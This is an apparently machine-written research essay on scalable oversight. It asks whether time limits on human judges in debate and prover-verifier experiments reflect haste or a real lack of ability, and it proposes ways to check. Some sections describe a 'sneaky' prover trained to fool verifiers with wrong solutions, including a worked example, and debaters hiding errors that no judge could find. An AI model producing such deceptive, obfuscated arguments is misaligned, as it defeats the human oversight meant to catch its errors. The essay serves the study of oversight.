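In the QuALITY experiment, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the trained model and the reward model, or to neither. They therefore didn't test the main case scalable oversight is meant to address, in which a well-informed model learns from a grader that can't check its claims. The most useful additional run would give the full story only to the trained model. People would then need to judge the results, some with three minutes and others with enough time to read the whole story.

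## Telling haste from lack of ability

Suppose Wen and colleagues had given their readers an hour for each answer instead of three minutes, and the readers had caught nearly all the wrong answers. The three-minute results would then show that people in a hurry accept a model's wrong answers, but they would be much weaker evidence about people who are less capable than the model.

The main objection to time limits is that a single score doesn't show whether a judge was rushed or lacks ability. A time limit stops a judge early on the speed–accuracy curve, while a real lack of ability lowers the level at which the curve flattens out. After five minutes, a judge who would reach 95% in an hour and a judge who would never get past 62% might both be right 60% of the time.

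The objection applies to both successes and failures. An assistant that raises hurried judges' accuracy from 60% to 80% may only have saved them reading, so it might not help a judge who has read everything and still can't tell who is right. A method may also fail because judges had no time to use it. This may explain why debate didn't help in the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, which gave judges five minutes per judgement, although the researchers had based that limit on how long a pilot group needed.

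The distinction between haste and lack of ability isn't always clear, because less skilled people are often slower. An amateur may need a whole day to follow a proof that a mathematician reads in ten minutes, and with ten years to study, the amateur could become a mathematician. Here, a judge "lacks ability" if they still couldn't do the task after spending as much time on it as anyone reasonably could.

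### What people do when time is short

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) recorded what people looked at as they made choices with and without a time limit. Sixteen students at Duke University each made 40 choices among four gambles. Every gamble had four possible outcomes, with payoffs between one cent and $9.99. The screen hid the four probabilities and 16 payoffs in boxes, and each box opened only while the student pointed the mouse at it. Half the choices had no time limit, and the other half had a limit of 15 seconds.

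| Measure | No limit | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened (including repeats) | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Time spent looking at open boxes | 25.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Time per box | 0.67 seconds | 0.49 seconds |
| Share of looking time spent on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% |
| Accuracy (0 = random choice, 1 = always the best gamble on average) | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The students sped up, spending about a quarter less time on each box. They also filtered, paying slightly more attention to the outcome that mattered most. But they opened only half as many boxes, which accounted for most of the time saved. In a typical hurried choice, they never saw some of the 20 numbers.

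The students also showed signs of changing strategy, more often comparing all four gambles on one outcome at a time instead of working out what each gamble was worth. The evidence for this is weaker, because the main measure just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

In a second experiment, ten students had 25 seconds. They sped up again, but showed only marginal evidence of filtering and none of changing strategy. Payne and colleagues therefore suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then filter, and change strategy only if that isn't enough. This order is more a hypothesis than a finding, because it comes from comparing two small groups.

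More recent eye-tracking research supports part of this account. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, people under time pressure looked at less information, and they seemed to focus on information that fitted the experimenters' wording of the choice. A hurried judge may be similarly swayed by how a debater frames a question.

Judges in oversight experiments behave in similar ways. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants had five minutes per story. They searched for unusual phrases and rarely cross-examined the assistant, which looks like filtering. Some of the judges who had 90 seconds read the quotations and ignored the arguments, but haste wasn't the only reason. Several did so because an argument had misled them earlier.

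The quickest strategy is to accept the AI's answer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Under time pressure, those who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding overrelied on it compared with people in the other conditions. This difference did not appear without time pressure. A tight limit can therefore make an experiment measure how much judges trust an assistant rather than how well they check its work.

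The students in Payne and colleagues' study also adapted to the time limit. Their accuracy suffered mainly in the first 20 choices, and in the last 20 they did about as well with the limit as without it. If each judge in an oversight experiment answers only a few questions, the results may partly reflect how unfamiliar the judges are with the time limit.

### Real reviewers are hurried too

One reply to the objection is that people who check AI outputs at work are often short of time, so haste is worth studying for its own sake. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which is about governing AI in fields where errors are costly, puts the problem as an inequality:

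V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' total available time. Suppose an insurer has 500 AI-written decisions to review each week, each needing 15 minutes, and its reviewers have 75 hours in total. Proper review would take 125 hours, so the reviewers must either skip 200 decisions or cut each review to nine minutes.

The same paper cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Promotion presumably doesn't make an examiner less able, so the lost time is the likely cause.

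The reply works best when an experiment reproduces the time pressure of a real workplace. The law students in the Los Angeles court experiment had more time per case than the court's attorneys do, but Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long follow-up study in the court itself, where the time pressure will be real.

An experiment at OpenAI is a harder case. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky, and rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky. In each round, they trained a verifier on examples from earlier provers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They hoped that solutions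 a small model could check would also be easier for people to check.

Seventy-five people judged solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and made 15,983 judgements in total. They could not use scratch paper, a calculator, ChatGPT or the internet. Their instructions included a warning that they might not have time to read everything and that "this is by design". Anyone who ran out of time had to guess from what they had read.

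The researchers also trained a comparison model only to get the right answer. It solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge as training went on, and by the end people judged them about as well as the starting model's. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the starting model.

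These judges could probably have solved most of the problems themselves with paper and a few minutes, so nearly all of their disadvantage came from the limits on time and tools. In one of the sneaky prover's solutions, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate should pay $75 instead of $100. A judge with 45 seconds and no calculator could easily miss this mistake, though anyone with a calculator could find it.

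It is also unclear why the solutions from the model trained only for correct answers were so hard to judge. They grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. Extra length makes a solution harder to judge in 45 seconds even if every line is clear, but more time would not help with an unintelligible one. Testing some of the solutions without a time limit would have shown how much of the difficulty came from each cause.

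The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training makes solutions easier to check quickly. Kirchner and colleagues also hope the training will help people evaluate models with superhuman abilities, but results from time-limited judges on easy mathematics are much weaker evidence for that.

Their abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions during training. That result comes from a pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit, which the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The judges saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they may have become tired or bored. The main experiment avoided this by mixing the rounds and limiting each person to four hours.

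### Tasks too long for anyone to finish

A second reply is that lack of time and lack of ability become hard to tell apart when a task is long enough. Parrish and colleagues named two situations in which people can't easily find the truth for themselves: when a dense technical text requires expert knowledge, and when the answer would take a great deal of time to find in a long text. They chose the long text as their case study.

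An investigator checking ten million company emails for evidence of fraud would need about 14 working years to read them all at ten seconds each. The investigator could understand any of the emails, but in practice depends on an AI's summary as much as someone who can't read the language. A judge given 90 seconds with a 5,000-word story is a reasonable small-scale model of this situation.

But the similarity is limited, because more people can make up for a shortage of time. A hundred readers could get through the emails in about seven weeks, but a hundred people who had never studied chemistry could not check a proof about molecular orbitals by taking a page each. An assistant that finds the ten incriminating emails also solves most of the investigator's problem, while pointing the non-chemists to the decisive equation would barely help them. So this reply holds if the main difficulty of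 future oversight is the quantity of AI output, and is much less convincing if the main difficulty is understanding that output.

Judges would miss the flaws in some arguments however much time they had. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes debates in which one debater breaks a question into many smaller ones and answers each. Exactly one answer is wrong, but finding it would take more computation than either debater can manage. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to show where the argument fails. A judge less capable than both debaters has no realistic chance of finding the error.

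The paper proposes changing the rules of the debate instead of giving the judge more time. Under the new rules, the opponent estimates how likely each smaller answer is to be right and no longer has to find the error. Its estimates are good enough if the first debater can't distinguish them, on average, from the truth. In an invented example with 1,000 steps, the opponent might give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors were independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps were right would be only 37%, so the argument would no longer be convincing.

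Experiments with a time limit and a story can't simulate this problem, because a patient reader can find the decisive passage in the story. Michael and colleagues also warn that on some questions, both debaters may make arguments too complex for the judge to understand. They hope that judges will then at least report being unsure, but their own judges were often overconfident when they felt nearly certain.

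### Checking for haste

An experimenter can find out how much haste affected a particular result without settling this argument in general. The table lists five checks for an experiment that has already used a time limit, from easiest to hardest to apply.

| Check | Result that points to haste | Result that points to lack of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit | Unassisted judges come close to the expert reference | They remain far below it |
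| Vary the limit, with and without assistance | The assistant helps much less when judges have more time | It helps about as much as before |
| Record who runs out of time | Most judges are still working when time runs out | Most finish with time to spare |
| Compare kinds of error | Judges never read the decisive evidence | Judges read it and still drew the wrong conclusion |
| Repeat with unhurried non-experts | A method that helped hurried judges no longer helps | It still helps |

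Removing the limit works best with new judges, because people who have worked under time pressure may keep working the same way without it. In the first experiment of *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without a timer. Their behaviour changed when the timer was introduced, but stayed much the same after it was removed. An experimenter who removed the limit halfway through might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the judges lacked ability. Randomly assigning each judge to one time limit for the whole experiment avoids this.

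Finishing early is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The 90-second judges typically finished in about a minute, but a visible clock and payment per task can hurry people even when they have enough time. In Payne and colleagues' second experiment, the students looked at open boxes for only 12.8 of their 25 seconds, compared with 26.2 seconds when they had no limit. Moving the mouse and choosing a gamble took up some of the remaining time, but probably not all of it.

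When comparing errors, experimenters need a group without a time limit, because people also make careless mistakes when nobody is timing them. Michael and colleagues' judges had no time limit, but they stopped after a single round in 25% of the debates they got wrong, and misread or misinterpreted the question in 17%. Only 4% of those debates were hard for even an attentive judge to follow. These percentages come from few debates, but since errors typical of haste also occur without a time limit, finding them in a timed group doesn't prove that the limit caused them. Experimenters need to check whether such errors become rarer when the limit is removed.

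Experimenters could also show judges the decisive passage after a wrong verdict and ask whether they want to change their answer. A judge who changes it at once probably lacked only the time to find the passage. If the judge reads the passage carefully and still keeps the wrong answer, the judge probably lacked something other than time. Experimenters should ask the same question after some correct verdicts too, so that judges don't take it as a hint that they were wrong.

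### Two time limits, with and without help

The second check needs four groups of judges. In an invented example, the judges decide whether summaries of long engineering reports are accurate, and experts with no time limit are right 94% of the time.

| Time allowed | Without assistant | With assistant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 56% | 76% | 20 points |
| 60 minutes | 88% | 90% | 2 points |

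The assistant mostly saves judges reading time, which can look like a success for oversight when judges are hurried. It closes 53% of the gap between unaided judges and experts when judges have five minutes. But judges with an hour do better alone than hurried judges do with help, and the gain from the assistant shrinks by 18 points when judges have time to read for themselves.

If judges with an hour had instead been right 60% of the time alone and 81% with help, haste could not explain the 21-point gain, because the assistant would be giving judges something that an extra 55 minutes does not.

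This design can also show that a method that seems to have failed works when judges have more time. Suppose the assistant raised accuracy only from 56% to 57% when judges had five minutes, but from 60% to 80% when they had an hour. If the researchers had tested only hurried judges, they would have abandoned a useful method because the judges had too little time to use it.

With 200 independent judgements in each of the four groups, the 18-point change in the first example would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Researchers would need about four times as many judgements to detect a 9-point change equally reliably. Zhi and colleagues used this kind of design for their essay experiment.

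### Non-experts with time to spare

The last check is to remove the time limit and use people who would struggle even without one. Recchia and colleagues came close to this with their questions on law, medicine and Lojban. They worried that the median of seven minutes per question in their first study had been too short, so in the second they asked for about 20 minutes of web research.

In the second wave of that study, people could also take longer and were offered a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. Few took the extra time. Those who saw only GPT-4's answer were right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for those who also had its research suggestions, a difference that could easily be chance. A tight time limit therefore doesn't explain why the suggestions failed to help. They may have been too poor, since experts thought that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a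 useful direction.

Debate did better in a similar experiment by Carro and colleagues. Non-experts, who again had no tight time limit, became more accurate after reading debates on unfamiliar science and technology.

More time may not help a judge who starts with the wrong belief. Recchia and colleagues found that doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. But *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* cites an experiment in which extra time made people less attached to the AI's recommendation and more willing to use their own knowledge. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether extra time makes judges more or less accurate when their first impression is wrong. If it makes them less accurate, bias would be a third explanation for poor judging, alongside haste and lack of ability.

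### Whether artificial limits are still needed

When Bowman and colleagues ran their experiment in 2022, they needed a time limit to make people worse than the model at answering questions about a short story. Models now outperform most people on many tasks even when the people have no time limit. For example, Recchia and colleagues' participants did much worse than GPT-3.5 when working without help, and the gap didn't depend on a time limit.

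If the judge is a model, experimenters can set the gap in ability fairly precisely. Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier, measured by the computation used to train it. Training went similarly with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds.

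The best argument for keeping artificial limits is that an experimenter can control a judge's time exactly, but can't adjust a person's ability the same way. To study a real gap in expertise, the experimenter has to find different people for each level of skill, and they will differ in other ways too.

Artificial limits also let researchers use questions with known answers. Experiments with non-experts can do this only while some experts still know more than the participants.

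Short limits also save judges' time. At 45 seconds each, Kirchner and colleagues' 15,983 judgements took at most 200 hours, while at 20 minutes each they would have taken more than 5,300. Many differences between oversight methods are small enough that researchers need thousands of judgements to detect them.

These reasons justify using a time limit as one condition of an experiment, but not as the only source of the judge's weakness. Researchers could compare many methods cheaply with hurried judges, then test the most promising ones and a few of the failures with non-experts who have plenty of time. Retesting only the promising methods would exclude any that take time to use.
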